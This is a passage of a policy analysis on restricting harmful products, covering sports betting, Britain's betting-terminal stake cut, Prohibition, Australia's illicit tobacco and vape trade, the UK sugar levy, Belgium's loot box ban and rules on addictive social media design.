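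In May 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had stopped most states from allowing sports betting. By the end of 2025, 39 states and Washington, D.C., had legalised it, and most of them let people bet by phone. Betting companies kept nearly $14 billion of their customers' stakes in 2024, up from less than half a billion in 2018.

States also take a share of gamblers' losses. New York takes 51% of the companies' betting revenue, which brought it about $1 billion in 2024. This is only around 1% of New York's tax revenue, and no state would go bankrupt without betting money. But a legislator who wants to ban phone betting has to propose cutting school budgets or raising taxes to replace it.

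Evidence of harm emerged after legal betting had begun to bring in money. The economists Brett Hollenbeck, Poet Larsen and Davide Proserpio compared credit records in states that legalised betting at different times. They found that average credit scores fell by about 0.3% after legalisation, and by more where people could bet online, while bankruptcies and debts sent to collectors increased. The average fall is small partly because it includes the large majority of people, who don't bet.

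Scott Baker and four colleagues used household bank transactions instead, and found that people who took up online betting did not cut back much on other gambling or shopping. The bettors put less into savings and investments, and those who were already short of money ran up more credit card debt and overdrew their accounts more often. Both studies compare states, so another change in the early-legalising states could explain part of the result. That change would have to affect both credit records and bank accounts, though, and mostly where phone betting was involved.

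So far the states have mainly responded by taxing betting companies more. In 2025 Illinois began charging companies 25 cents for each of their first 20 million online bets a year and 50 cents for each one after that. New Jersey, Maryland and Louisiana raised their tax rates the same year. A charge per bet may discourage very small, frequent bets, but it also means the state would lose more revenue if people stopped betting.

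Major League Baseball secured one of the clearer limits on what people can bet. After federal prosecutors charged two pitchers in November 2025 with rigging individual pitches for gamblers, the league agreed with the main betting companies to cap bets on single pitches at $200. Baseball's owners had a financial interest in a limit because they depend on fans believing that the game is honest. Members of Congress reintroduced a bill in March 2025 to set national standards, including restrictions on advertising and on how often people can deposit money, but it had not passed by the end of the year.

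The American experience fits Jensen's theory better than the Norwegian case does. It doesn't prove the theory, because many Americans also like betting on sport and might punish a legislator who took it away, even if the state earned nothing from it.

### Britain's betting shops

British bookmakers' fixed-odds betting terminals let customers play roulette on a screen for up to £100 a spin, and players lost about £1.8 billion a year on them. In April 2019 the government cut the maximum stake to £2. The bookmakers were well organised and got no compensation, but they failed to prevent the cut.

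The reduction was much larger than advisers had recommended. *The use of evidence in public health policy* (Snowdon, 2023) reports a calculation by the Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator. A nine-minute session allows 27 spins, and roulette players lose an average of 2.7% of each stake. A player staking £100 a spin would therefore lose £72.90 on average, but could lose £2,700 with very bad luck. The average loss over nine minutes was £35 on the ordinary slot machines in the same shops, which had £2 stakes and much faster play.

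The terminals would need a stake limit of about £50 to match that average, or £16 to match the slot machines' largest possible loss. The Commission recommended £30 or less. Another advisory board had warned in 2017 that a £2 limit would effectively abolish the terminals, which it thought went further than the evidence justified. Ministers pointed instead to the more than 170,000 sessions in one year that had each lost a player over £1,000, none with an average stake of £2 or less.

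An earlier, gentler rule had disappointing results. From 2015, customers had to take an extra step, such as asking staff, before staking more than £50. Bets above £50 fell by 45%, but bets between £40 and £50 rose sharply, sessions grew longer and total spending hardly changed.

Snowdon reverses Olson's argument. In his view, the concentrated interest was a small group of campaigners, and the unorganised majority were the customers, none of whom cared enough about roulette in betting shops to march for it. He is unsympathetic to such restrictions and thanks the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, for its support, but he is right that few customers spoke up. His theory explains the bookmakers' defeat less well, because they had far more money at stake than the campaigners and should have won if organisation were all that mattered.

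Support from other businesses helped the campaigners. Derek Webb, who had made a fortune by inventing casino card games, paid for the Campaign for Fairer Gambling. The trade association for amusement arcades, whose machines competed with the terminals, funded a study in which 58 gamblers played simulated roulette on laptops. The advisory board said the study had serious flaws and deserved no weight. Churches, local councils and members of parliament from several parties also supported a £2 limit, and by then public opinion was firmly against the terminals.

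The Treasury still had to be persuaded, because it took 25% of what players lost on the machines. The Budget of October 2018 raised the tax on online casino games from 15% to 21% to replace the lost revenue, but set both the tax rise and the stake cut for October 2019. Campaigners had expected the stake cut in April. Tracey Crouch, the minister responsible for gambling, resigned on 1 November in protest at the delay. Many Conservatives were ready to vote against their own government, so within two weeks ministers moved both changes to April.

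So Britain compensated the state but not the bookmakers, and in July 2019 William Hill said it planned to close about 700 shops. Perhaps a government needs to pay only the losers whom the public likes. That would explain why Norway paid the Red Cross and not the machine operators, and why Australia's clubs were so hard to beat. But this explanation was fitted to a handful of cases after the event, and it provides no way to measure sympathy before the vote.

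The replacement tax also gave the Treasury a larger financial stake in online gambling, which people can do at any hour without leaving home. In November 2025 the government announced it would raise the rate again in April 2026, from 21% to 40%.

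## Illegal supply and substitutes

British gamblers who disliked the £2 limit in betting shops could legally play roulette on their phones instead. When a restriction leaves users with no appealing legal substitute at a price they will pay, someone may sell them an illegal product. A rule can do a lot of good even if many people break it, though opponents of restrictions often treat an illegal trade as proof that the rule has done more harm than good.

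### Evasion and backfire

People evade a restriction by breaking it or finding a way round it, as many Australian children did with the ban on social media accounts. Even when people evade it, a restriction backfires only if the harm it causes, for example through an illegal trade, exceeds the harm it prevents.

Suppose that 100 people use a legal product and each suffers one unit of harm. A ban makes 60 of them stop, and the other 40 switch to an illegal version that is k times as harmful per user. Total harm goes from 100 units to 40k, so the ban backfires only if

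40k > 100, or k > 2.5

The more people switch, the less harmful the illegal version has to be for the ban to backfire:

| Users who switch to the illegal product | The ban backfires if that product is more than |
|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 5 times as harmful |
| 40 of 100 | 2.5 times as harmful |
| 60 of 100 | 1.67 times as harmful |
| 80 of 100 | 1.25 times as harmful |

This leaves out violence among sellers and the cost of policing them. If the illegal version is 1.5 times as harmful, the 40 remaining users suffer 60 units of harm, so violence and policing would have to add more than 40 units for the ban to backfire.

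The example also assumes that every user suffers equally, but the people who keep buying after a ban are probably the most dependent. If those 40 people suffered 70 of the original 100 units of harm, an illegal version only 1.43 times as harmful would bring the total back to 100. The threshold in the original example also drops, from 2.5 to 2, if use was already falling and only 80 people would still have used the product without the ban.

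Newspapers usually report the illegal share of the market, which is a poor measure of harm. For example, a market might have 90 smokers who buy legal cigarettes and 10 who buy illegal ones. If, after a tax rise, 20 buy legal ones and 30 buy illegal ones, the illegal share has risen from 10% to 60% even though half of the smokers have quit.

### How the United States went dry

The campaign for national Prohibition grew out of Protestant churches, mainly Baptist, Methodist and evangelical. Its main organisations were the Women's Christian Temperance Union and the Anti-Saloon League, and most of its supporters were women and native-born whites. *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict* (García-Jimeno, 2011) explains that these supporters were not a majority at first, but won because Republicans and Democrats were often so evenly matched that a few temperance voters could decide a local election.

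The League supported whichever candidate would vote dry and avoided joining either party. In the House of Representatives, 140 Democrats and 138 Republicans voted for the Eighteenth Amendment, while 64 Democrats and 62 Republicans voted against it. The League also worked gradually, from towns and counties up to states. The share of American counties with some form of prohibition rose from no more than 15% in 1900 to almost 80% just before the amendment. Many of these counties were rural, though, so the figure exaggerates how many Americans had chosen to live under a ban.

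Taxes on alcohol had supplied roughly a third of federal revenue, which was a serious obstacle to a national ban. The Sixteenth Amendment of 1913 allowed a federal income tax, which soon raised far more than alcohol taxes ever had, so the Treasury had much less reason to oppose a ban. The First World War also helped campaigners, who could accuse brewers, many of them German American, of wasting grain that soldiers needed.

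Congress approved the Eighteenth Amendment in December 1917, the states ratified it by January 1919, and it took effect a year later. It banned the manufacture, sale, transport, import and export of "intoxicating liquors" for drinking. The Volstead Act, which Congress passed to enforce it, counted anything with at least 0.5% alcohol as intoxicating. That included beer, which surprised some supporters who had expected a ban only on spirits.

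The law did not forbid drinking, and people could keep the alcohol they already had and serve it to guests at home. A rich person with a full cellar could therefore drink legally for years. Doctors could prescribe whiskey, clergy could obtain wine for religious services, and households could make cider and fruit juice, which ferment if left alone.

### How much Americans drank

Illegal alcohol sales went unrecorded, so economists have had to estimate drinking during Prohibition from its harms. In 1991, Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel used deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness, and hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis. They estimated that consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then rose to 60% or 70% within several years. It increased little immediately after repeal and took about another decade to recover fully.

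If we take these figures at face value, Prohibition cut American drinking by about a third in the long run. Illegal alcohol would then have cancelled the benefit if it was only about 1.4 to 1.7 times as harmful as legal alcohol. It may well have been more harmful. *From Prohibition to Regulation* notes that some of it was adulterated or poisonous, and that smugglers preferred spirits to beer because a lorryload of spirits was worth much more.

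But Prohibition may not have caused all of that fall. *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that consumption per person had been falling since 1910 and reached its lowest point in the depression of 1921. It began to rise again the next year, while the ban was still in force.

Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition's effect on drinking was modest and "possibly even" positive, meaning that it might have increased drinking slightly. He offered three possible explanations: drinkers may not respond much to price, the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or alcohol may not have become much more expensive because bootleggers escaped taxes and regulations at little cost. He found some support for the third in the available data.

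Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, compared death rates across states and found that national Prohibition had reduced cirrhosis by about 10% to 20%. Earlier state bans had hardly any effect, perhaps because people could bring in alcohol from neighboring states. Cirrhosis takes years to develop and mostly affects heavy drinkers, so total drinking may not have fallen by the same proportion. The result does suggest that Prohibition helped some of the heaviest drinkers, though much less than its supporters had promised.

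### How communities changed their minds

Supporters of Prohibition expected it to reduce crime. García-Jimeno used records from American cities between 1911 and 1936 to work out how people reacted when crime rose instead. His model combines data on homicides, arrests for drunkenness, police spending and public opinion. It separates support for a ban based on moral views of drinking, which hardly change, from support based on beliefs about how a ban will affect crime, which people can revise.

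In the model, each city decides how strictly to enforce Prohibition, according to its residents' morals and beliefs. Enforcement affects the homicide rate, which residents use to update their beliefs before choosing again. At the start, people's moral views varied a great deal, but nearly everyone was very optimistic about Prohibition's effects on crime. Cities with strong support for Prohibition enforced it more strictly at first, while cities with little support saw larger increases in crime and larger changes in opinion.

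Enforcement itself may have made the trade more violent. Arrests and raids scare off small sellers and leave the market to those more likely to be violent. Sellers also can't take each other to court over unpaid debts, and the police have less time for other crimes. In the published version, *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict* (García-Jimeno, 2016), enforcement accounts for a 15% rise in the homicide rate. As cities learned this, they relaxed enforcement, and the alcohol market recovered to 60% of its old size.

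Speakeasies survived partly because residents of many cities chose not to enforce the law more strictly, which would probably have reduced drinking but led to more killings. The model also implies that a less hopeful public would have enforced the law less from the beginning. There would then have been fewer murders in the 1920s, but the public would have learned more slowly because it would have seen less evidence of the law's harms.

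This depends on the model being roughly right about how voters think and what else drove crime, and homicide has many causes. But some prominent supporters of Prohibition described changing their minds in this way. John D. Rockefeller Jr., for example, later wrote that "respect for the law has been greatly lessened" and that crime had risen to an unprecedented level.

### Why repeal came in 1933

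Disappointment with Prohibition was not enough to end it. In 1928 voters elected Herbert Hoover, who supported it, and in 1929 Congress sharply increased the penalties for bootlegging. Yet in 1933 the country repealed the constitutional amendment that had established Prohibition, even though repeal required the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states.

During the Great Depression, income tax receipts fell by well over half from 1930 to 1933, just as demands on the government grew. Those receipts had let the government do without alcohol taxes during Prohibition. Legal alcohol offered revenue, as well as jobs in breweries, bars and bottling plants. Some rich opponents of Prohibition, such as the industrialist Pierre du Pont, also hoped that a tax on beer would let the government cut taxes on their incomes.

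The Democrats promised repeal in their 1932 platform and won the election easily. Congress legalised and taxed weak beer in April 1933. It also sent the repeal amendment to specially elected state conventions rather than state legislatures, where rural voters and the Anti-Saloon League had disproportionate influence. Ratification was complete on 5 December. The following year, alcohol taxes supplied about 9% of federal revenue.

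Crime helps explain why so many people were willing to give up on Prohibition, but the Depression better explains why they repealed it in 1933. If the government hadn't needed revenue, the law might have lasted several more years with less and less enforcement. We can't be sure, because public opinion was still changing when the Depression began.

Prohibition passed the first of the four tests of success, adoption, by a wide margin. It failed the second, survival, when it was repealed after nearly 14 years, and the third, enforcement, at least in the big cities, where people broke the law openly.

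The fourth test, whether Prohibition reduced total harm, is a much closer call than people usually assume. In the 1920s, cirrhosis killed about 7 in every 100,000 Americans each year. If Prohibition had lowered that rate by 10% to 20%, it prevented roughly one or two deaths per 100,000. The homicide rate was about 8 per 100,000, so if enforcement had raised it by 15%, it caused roughly one extra death per 100,000. This rough calculation leaves out the drunken accidents Prohibition prevented, the people blinded or killed by bad liquor, and the harm done by corrupt police.

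Charles Fain Lehman argues in National Affairs that adding up harms always involves value judgments, so neither side can win that way. That is too pessimistic when the totals are far apart, but it is about right for Prohibition. The evidence doesn't clearly show that Prohibition backfired, though it is the usual example of a restriction that did.

### Australia's cigarettes and vapes

Australia made cigarettes very expensive without banning them. In 2026 the federal tax, or excise, was about A$1.53 per cigarette. According to Clearing the Air's *Australian Senate committee calls for wider legal vape sales* (2026), a typical pack of 20 cost A$42.99, including A$30.57 in excise. Chapman (2026), a long-time campaigner for tobacco control, puts the price of illegal packs at A$10 to A$15.

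The rules on vapes are closer to prohibition. Australia first required a prescription for nicotine vapes. It banned imports of disposable vapes in January 2024 and extended the ban in March to all vapes outside the medical system, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*. Since July 2024, only pharmacies have been allowed to sell vapes, even those without nicotine. Adults can now buy weaker vapes in mint, menthol or tobacco flavour without a prescription after talking to a pharmacist, up to a month's supply at a time.

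Smoking has kept falling. The main evidence is a national household survey by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a government agency. More than 17,500 people answered it in 2025. The figures below come from Xinhua's *Australian smoking rate fell to new low in 2025* (2026) and from Chapman:

| | 2022–23 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke daily, aged 14 and over | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| Vape daily, aged 14 and over | 3.5% | 3.6% |
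| Currently vape, aged 14 to 17 | 9.7% | 6.4% |
| Currently vape, aged 18 to 24 | 20.6% | 14.0% |
| Used any nicotine product in the past year | 17.4% | 15.2% |
| Smokers who had recently used illegal tobacco | 16.7% | 34% |

Daily vaping had risen from 0.5% in 2016, according to the AIHW, so even the flat figure is a change of direction.

### How large the illegal trade is

The *Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner Report 2024-25* (2025), by the official who coordinates Australia's national policy on the trade, estimates that 50% to 60% of tobacco sold in the country was illegal. It subtracts legal imports, which had fallen by more than half in two years, from an estimate of how much tobacco people smoked. The low figure assumes that smoking kept declining, and the high figure assumes that it rose. The household survey published afterwards therefore points towards the low end.

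The Commissioner's estimate for vapes is 95.7%. It comes from a survey of 4,000 nicotine users that classed any disposable or fruit-flavoured vape as illegal, along with almost anything bought outside a pharmacy. The exact figure may be wrong, but few people can be using legal vapes, because companies legally imported only about 524,000 that year. Authorities seized 7.5 million illegal vaping products in the same year.

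The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) published a higher figure in June 2026. It used traces of nicotine in sewage to estimate that 80% of all nicotine consumed in 2025 was illegal, up from 12% in 2017. Some newspapers reported this as 80% of cigarettes, but nobody can tell from sewage whether nicotine came from a cigarette, a vape or a pouch. *The Illicit Tobacco Crisis in Australia*, a report by opposition politicians on the Coalition Taskforce to Tackle Illegal Tobacco, puts the ABS figure at 69% on a scope and period comparable with the Commissioner's.

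The ABS also found that total nicotine consumption had risen by 40% since 2017, while the population grew by 14%. Consumption per person therefore rose by 23%, which is hard to reconcile with a survey that found fewer people smoking. Chapman responds that the remaining users may each be taking in more nicotine, especially from vapes that now deliver thousands of concentrated puffs.

He may be partly right, but the change would have to be large. The share of people who smoked daily plus the share who vaped daily fell from 12.5% in 2016 to 9.2% in 2025. If daily users account for nearly all nicotine, each would have to consume about two thirds more than before. The real increase could be smaller, because this double-counts people who do both and leaves out occasional users and nicotine patches.

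Alternatively, more people may be hiding their smoking from the survey. Chapman finds this implausible because nobody has been prosecuted for possessing small amounts and the same survey asks about heroin. Embarrassment could also make people lie, but it would need to have grown a lot in three years. The University of Sydney's *New data shows just 5.6 percent of Australians now smoke daily* (2026) adds that a different company ran the survey in 2025, which may have affected the results, although state surveys also show declines.

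A separate study of sewage supports the view that tobacco use is falling. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) estimated in *National Wastewater Surveillance of Illicit Tobacco and Vaping Use Trends in Australia* that illegal tobacco use grew from about 1,350 tonnes in 2017 to 3,400 tonnes in 2023. Total tobacco use declined over the same period, according to the University of Queensland's *Wastewater samples reveal soaring illicit tobacco trends* (2026), while the share of nicotine from vapes and other products rose from 5.4% to 26.3%. Most likely, fewer Australians smoke, many smokers buy illegal tobacco, and some people are consuming much more nicotine in other forms.

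### Lost revenue and violence

Australia's tobacco excise raised A$16.3 billion in 2019–20 and A$7.7 billion in 2024–25. The treasury expected only A$5.5 billion in 2025–26, as Michael West Media's *‘Simple’ tax solution dismissed as illegal tobacco cure* reports. Some of the fall is good news, because it comes from people quitting.

The Commissioner estimates that illegal sales evaded between A$7.7 billion and A$11.8 billion of excise in 2024–25. The estimate assumes that everyone who bought an illegal pack would otherwise have bought a legal one. Many of them would have smoked less or quit at the legal price, which was three times as high, so the government could not have collected that much.

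Most of the profits have gone to organised crime groups, which have fought over them. The Commissioner's report links the trade to murders, extortion and arson but gives no national total, because police forces don't consistently record whether tobacco was the motive. These harms also reach people who never chose the product, such as the owner of a shop next to one that is firebombed.

### Did restriction or weak enforcement cause the trade?

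In August 2026 a Senate committee led by the opposition Liberal Party concluded that the pharmacy rule had "pushed consumers towards the black market". It recommended a system like New Zealand's, where ordinary shops sell regulated vapes. It also wanted to freeze the tobacco excise, and to cut it as part of a wider package. Labor and Greens senators disagreed. Other politicians have proposed specific cuts to the excise, with One Nation suggesting 75% and the Coalition taskforce up to 80%.

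The price gap clearly supports this view, since nobody would smuggle cigarettes to sell at A$15 a pack if legal ones cost A$12. Shepparton News reported that even Enver Erdogan, a minister in Victoria's Labor government, called it "undeniable" that the excise had contributed.

Health groups and the Commissioner, Amber Shuhyta, put more weight on enforcement. Shuhyta told a state inquiry that the evidence had not shown excise to be the "sole or primary driver". In its *Inquiry into the illegal tobacco crisis in Australia*, the Australian Medical Association blames fragmented regulation and weak controls on shops, which let dealers trade openly in suburbs and country towns.

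Fines for illegal tobacco and vapes totalled only A$27.6 million in 2024–25, while the Commissioner estimates that criminals made between A$4.1 billion and A$6.9 billion from tobacco alone. The fines were less than 1% of profits, so a dealer could treat them as a minor business expense. The authorities seized a record 2,244 tonnes of tobacco, but the shops stayed well stocked.

After Queensland imposed harsher laws on illegal sellers, legal cigarette sales there rose by 55%, according to The Queenslander's *Legal cigarette sales soar after black market crackdown* (2026). The excise hadn't fallen, so many smokers were evidently willing to pay the full price once cheap packs became harder to find. But if legal cigarettes had made up 45% of Queensland's market, the Commissioner's middle estimate for the country, a 55% rise would bring them to about 70% of the old total. Unless some smokers quit,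 about 30% of cigarettes would still be illegal. Some dealers may also have moved to other states.

An 80% cut in the excise would bring the price of a legal pack of 20 down to between A$16 and A$19, still slightly more than an illegal pack. Smugglers could lower their prices too, because they pay so little for the cigarettes. Legal cigarettes would cost less than half as much as before, including for teenagers. Economics for Health's *Cutting the Tobacco Excise Won’t Stop the Illegal Trade* (2026) rejects the Coalition's plan and points to countries that dealt with smuggling in other ways.

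For cigarettes, then, the tax created an opportunity for illegal sales, and weak enforcement let dealers take it. But the Commissioner's report finds that price doesn't seem to drive the illegal vape trade, because legal and illegal vapes aren't comparable products. Someone who wants a disposable mango vape can't buy a legal one at any price, so a tax cut wouldn't help. Letting legal shops sell a wider range would probably win back many customers, but more people might vape. Chapman cites current vaping rates of 13.8% in New Zealand and 6% in Australia, with similar rates of smoking. The harm from New Zealand's higher vaping rate depends on how many of its vapers would otherwise smoke.

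Australia's tobacco policy has clearly failed on enforcement, but it probably hasn't backfired so far. Illegal cigarettes are about as deadly as legal ones because tobacco smoke causes most of the harm in both. The tax would have increased harm to smokers only if it had left more people smoking than a lower tax would have, and smoking has fallen to a record low. Violence in the illegal trade could still make the policy harmful overall if it keeps growing.

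Australians have also reacted differently from Americans in the 1920s. Victoria introduced a bill in June 2026 to make illegal tobacco shops easier to close, so at least two states have responded to crime with more enforcement. Three quarters of people in the 2025 survey supported pharmacy-only vape sales, according to Quit's *90% of young people have never smoked* (2026). Support for raising tobacco tax was weaker, at 60% to 64% depending on how the government would spend the money. The University of Melbourne's student union reports that this is the lowest level of support since 2004.

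### When illegal supply is likely

A large illegal trade is most likely when many adults already depend on the product, when it is easy to make or import, when it costs much less than the legal version, and when users have no legal alternative they find acceptable. The cases so far vary on all four:

| | Dependent adults | Easy to make or import | Illegal version much cheaper | Acceptable legal alternative |
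|---|---|---|---|---|
| American alcohol in the 1920s | Many | Yes | No legal price | No |
| Australian cigarettes | Many | Yes | Yes | For some, pharmacy vapes |
| Australian vapes | Fewer, mostly young | Yes | Not the main attraction | No |
| Norwegian slot machines after 2007 | Some | No | No | For many, other games |
| Smoking in Irish pubs | Many | Not needed | No | Yes, smoking outside |

These circumstances explain why Norway could remove slot machines without creating a large illegal trade. A slot machine is heavy, needs a room full of customers and is hard to hide from an inspector. The same circumstances explain why Irish smokers, who only had to step outside to smoke, mostly obeyed the pub ban. Australia's experience with vapes suggests that an illegal trade can grow without a large price gap if the legal product is unappealing enough.

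Around 2000, about a fifth of the cigarettes smoked in Britain were illegal. The country had millions of dependent smokers and some of the highest tobacco taxes in Europe, and cigarettes were much cheaper a short ferry ride away. The government raised the tax further, but it also put more customs officers and scanners at the ports and pressed manufacturers to stop supplying smugglers. Within about ten years, the illegal share had fallen by roughly half. Few British smokers had tried vaping by then, so the switch to a legal substitute probably doesn't explain the fall.

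## Rules on how a product is designed

Governments can sometimes keep a legal product on sale and popular by regulating how companies make it instead of who may buy it. Smugglers then have little to sell.

A design rule leaves the product on sale but makes the producer change a feature that causes harm. Four rules for a sugary cola show how this differs from other approaches:

| Rule | What happens to the cola | Who has to change |
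|---|---|---|
| Ban on sale | It disappears from shops | Everyone who drinks it |
| Tax paid by the buyer | The same drink costs more | Buyers, if the price puts them off |
| Warning label | The same drink carries a warning | Buyers, if they read it and care |
| Design rule | The drink contains less sugar | The maker |

Democracies can regulate a product's design when users barely notice the change and producers can make it without losing much money, because few people then have a strong reason to fight the rule.

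The measures people accept most readily usually do the least, and ministers tend to choose them. *Carrots and sticks* (Bhattacharya, 2023) cites a study of English obesity strategies from 1992 to 2020, in which 140 policies helped people make healthier choices and 81 gave them information, while only five used disincentives such as taxes and none removed a choice entirely. A rule that changes a drink's recipe could also avoid this trade-off between acceptance and effect, because it reaches everyone who buys the drink, including people who ignore labels, without asking them to do anything.

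The main weakness is that the government has to define the harmful feature, and a company may find another design that has the same effect but falls outside the definition.

### Britain's levy on sugary drinks

The British soft drinks levy is legally a tax, but manufacturers and importers pay it, and they can avoid it by changing the recipe. The government announced it in March 2016 and began charging it in April 2018, which gave companies two years to prepare. The original rates depended on sugar content:

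| Sugar per 100 ml | Levy per litre | Levy on a 330 ml can |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 g | None | None |
| 5 g to under 8 g | 18p | About 6p |
| 8 g or more | 24p | About 8p |

Pure fruit juice, drinks made mostly of milk and the products of very small companies were exempt.

The tiers gave companies a strong reason to cut sugar below 5 grams. Suppose a company sells 100 million litres a year of a drink with 10 grams of sugar, and earns 40p a litre before the levy. If it keeps the recipe and absorbs the levy, its profit falls from £40 million to £16 million. If it cuts the sugar to 4.9 grams, it pays no levy and makes more profit than that unless more than 60% of its customers leave. It could also keep the recipe and raise its price, but it would lose some customers. A flat tax per litre, like Philadelphia's, gives companies no such reason to remove sugar.

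The Treasury said that more than half of manufacturers had cut sugar before the levy began, removing 45 million kilograms a year. It had first expected the levy to raise about £520 million in its first year, but more than halved that forecast as companies changed their recipes.

Peter Scarborough and colleagues tracked the drinks on supermarket websites. If earlier trends had continued, 49% of the drinks the levy covered would have had at least 5 grams of sugar in February 2019, but only 15% did. The price of drinks that stayed in the top tier rose by less than a third of the levy, so companies or shops absorbed most of it.

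Coca-Cola kept its main recipe and paid the tax. When the maker of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, cut its sugar from 10.3 to 4.7 grams per 100 ml, some fans signed petitions and stockpiled the old version. But most drinkers could still buy something sweet at about the same price, because companies replaced much of the sugar with artificial sweeteners.

### What the levy did for health

David Pell and colleagues compared what British households bought a year after the levy began with what earlier trends predicted. Households bought about as much soft drink as expected, but the drinks contained 30 grams less sugar per household per week, a fall of about 10%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 56 grams. It also excludes drinks that people didn't take home, such as cans that teenagers bought and drank on the way back from school.

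The evidence on children's weight is mixed. Nina Rogers and colleagues used the measurements that English primary schools take of pupils aged 4 to 5 and 10 to 11. Nineteen months after the levy began, obesity among the older girls was 1.6 percentage points lower than expected from earlier trends, and the difference was largest in poor areas. The researchers found no overall improvement among older boys or among younger children of either sex. The result for boys is odd because they tend to drink more sugary drinks than girls. The study also had no comparison group of children without the levy, so something else may have helped the girls.

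A related study by Rogers and colleagues found that hospital admissions to remove children's decayed teeth were 12% below the predicted level. The study also lacked a comparison group, but sugar is more directly linked to tooth decay than soft drinks are to weight.

The levy clearly changed the drinks and probably cut the sugar people bought, but its effect on obesity is still uncertain. Many drinks ended up with just under 5 grams, so in November 2025 the government decided to lower the threshold to 4.5 grams from January 2028 and to include milk-based drinks. A government can respond to this kind of avoidance fairly easily when a laboratory can measure the harmful feature.

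### Belgium's loot boxes

A loot box is a random reward in a video game. A player who pays for one might get a star footballer for their team or something nearly worthless. In April 2018 Belgium's Gaming Commission, which regulates gambling, concluded that paid loot boxes met the existing legal definition of gambling, because players staked money on a game of chance in which they could win or lose. Companies that sold them without a licence risked criminal prosecution and fines of up to €800,000.

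The games stayed legal, so a company could comply by removing the paid boxes. Blizzard removed them from Overwatch in Belgium, and Electronic Arts stopped selling the currency that players used to buy random packs in its FIFA football games. Nintendo instead withdrew two phone games from the country.

In mid-2022 the legal researcher Leon Xiao checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium. He found that 82 still made money from loot boxes, which are paid random rewards, including 80% of the games rated suitable for children of 12. A year earlier, he and two colleagues had found loot boxes in 77 of the top 100 in Britain, which had not banned them. Xiao's check covered only the most profitable iPhone games, so it doesn't show how common loot boxes were in Belgian games as a whole, but a working ban should have made the most difference in those games.

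Xiao blames the failure mainly on enforcement. The regulator threatened companies with prosecution but lacked the resources to monitor a market where new games constantly appear, and companies that ignored the threat went unpunished. He argues that in some respects this may have been worse than having no rule. Parents could wrongly believe that the games were safe, and companies that broke the law could take the customers of those that had left the market. Players could also get round the blocks set up by law-abiding companies, and the biggest spenders had the most reason to try.

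The British soft drinks levy was much easier to enforce than the Belgian rule on games. A few large companies make most soft drinks, they must register with the tax authority, and an inspector can test a bottle for sugar. A Belgian inspector would have had to play each game long enough to find out what it sold, and then check again after each update.

Better enforcement would not have solved the problem of definition, as the shooting game Counter-Strike showed in France. In 2019 its publisher, Valve, began showing French players what was in a box before they paid. They no longer gambled on that box, but they had to buy it before they could see inside another one, so a player hoping for a rare item was still paying for a chance at it.

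### California's rule for under-16s

Campaigners against social media increasingly target its design. California's AB 1709 began as a complete ban on social media for children, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), which worked with legislators to change it. The final version requires platforms to stop offering "addictive" features to under-16s, such as infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. A platform that doesn't remove these features for under-16s must exclude that age group, according to CalMatters.

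The state Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 on 31 August 2026, according to Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group that co-sponsored it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September. Long Beach Post reports that the law takes effect in January 2027 and that the state attorney general will enforce it.

A week before California lawmakers voted on the bill, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay US states $18 billion to settle claims that its products harmed children. It also agreed to make changes similar to those in the bill, according to KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026). A law that requires its rivals to make similar changes may therefore cost Meta fairly little.

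The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says the amendments changed very little because almost every major platform uses automated feeds, so under-16s will still lose access to social media as it now exists. EFF's *Request for veto* (2026) argues that even a platform that complies would force young people onto a "dysfunctional, stripped-down version", which would violate their First Amendment right to find information and take part in public debate. It also objects that platforms would have to check ages, which creates privacy risks.

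California's AB 1709 applies "even with parental approval", as the Cato Institute complains in *New California Social Media Bill "Attacks Free Expression," Says Cato's David Inserra* (2026). The state's 2024 law on addictive feeds, by contrast, let companies provide them if parents agreed (Austin, *California cracks down on social media platforms sending addictive feeds to kids*, 2024).

EFF is right that the rule could turn into a ban, depending on how companies respond. A platform with millions of teenage users has a good reason to build a version for them, because it wants to keep them as users when they grow up. A small platform that earns little from teenagers may find it cheaper to shut them out. According to an analysis written for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would not have covered platforms whose feeds show the newest posts first. That would give platforms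 at least one fairly simple way to comply.

According to the same analysis, the attorney general could change which platforms the law covers, to keep it from going out of date. This would help with new services but wouldn't settle what counts as an addictive feature. For example, someone would have to decide whether a feed that stops after 200 videos and shows a "more" button is still infinite. New York's law on chatbot features for children, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October, raises similar questions.

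### What the European Union has done so far

The European Commission, the EU's executive, is trying to change social media design for adults as well as children. It is relying on the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the serious risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The act doesn't directly ban addictive design, as IET's *EU accuses TikTok of addictive design that may breach digital rules* points out.

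In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached EU law. It said that users could easily dismiss the app's screen-time reminders and that parental controls took parents time and skill to use. It said TikTok should disable infinite scroll "over time", add effective screen-time breaks and change how it recommends videos (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram, and it wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

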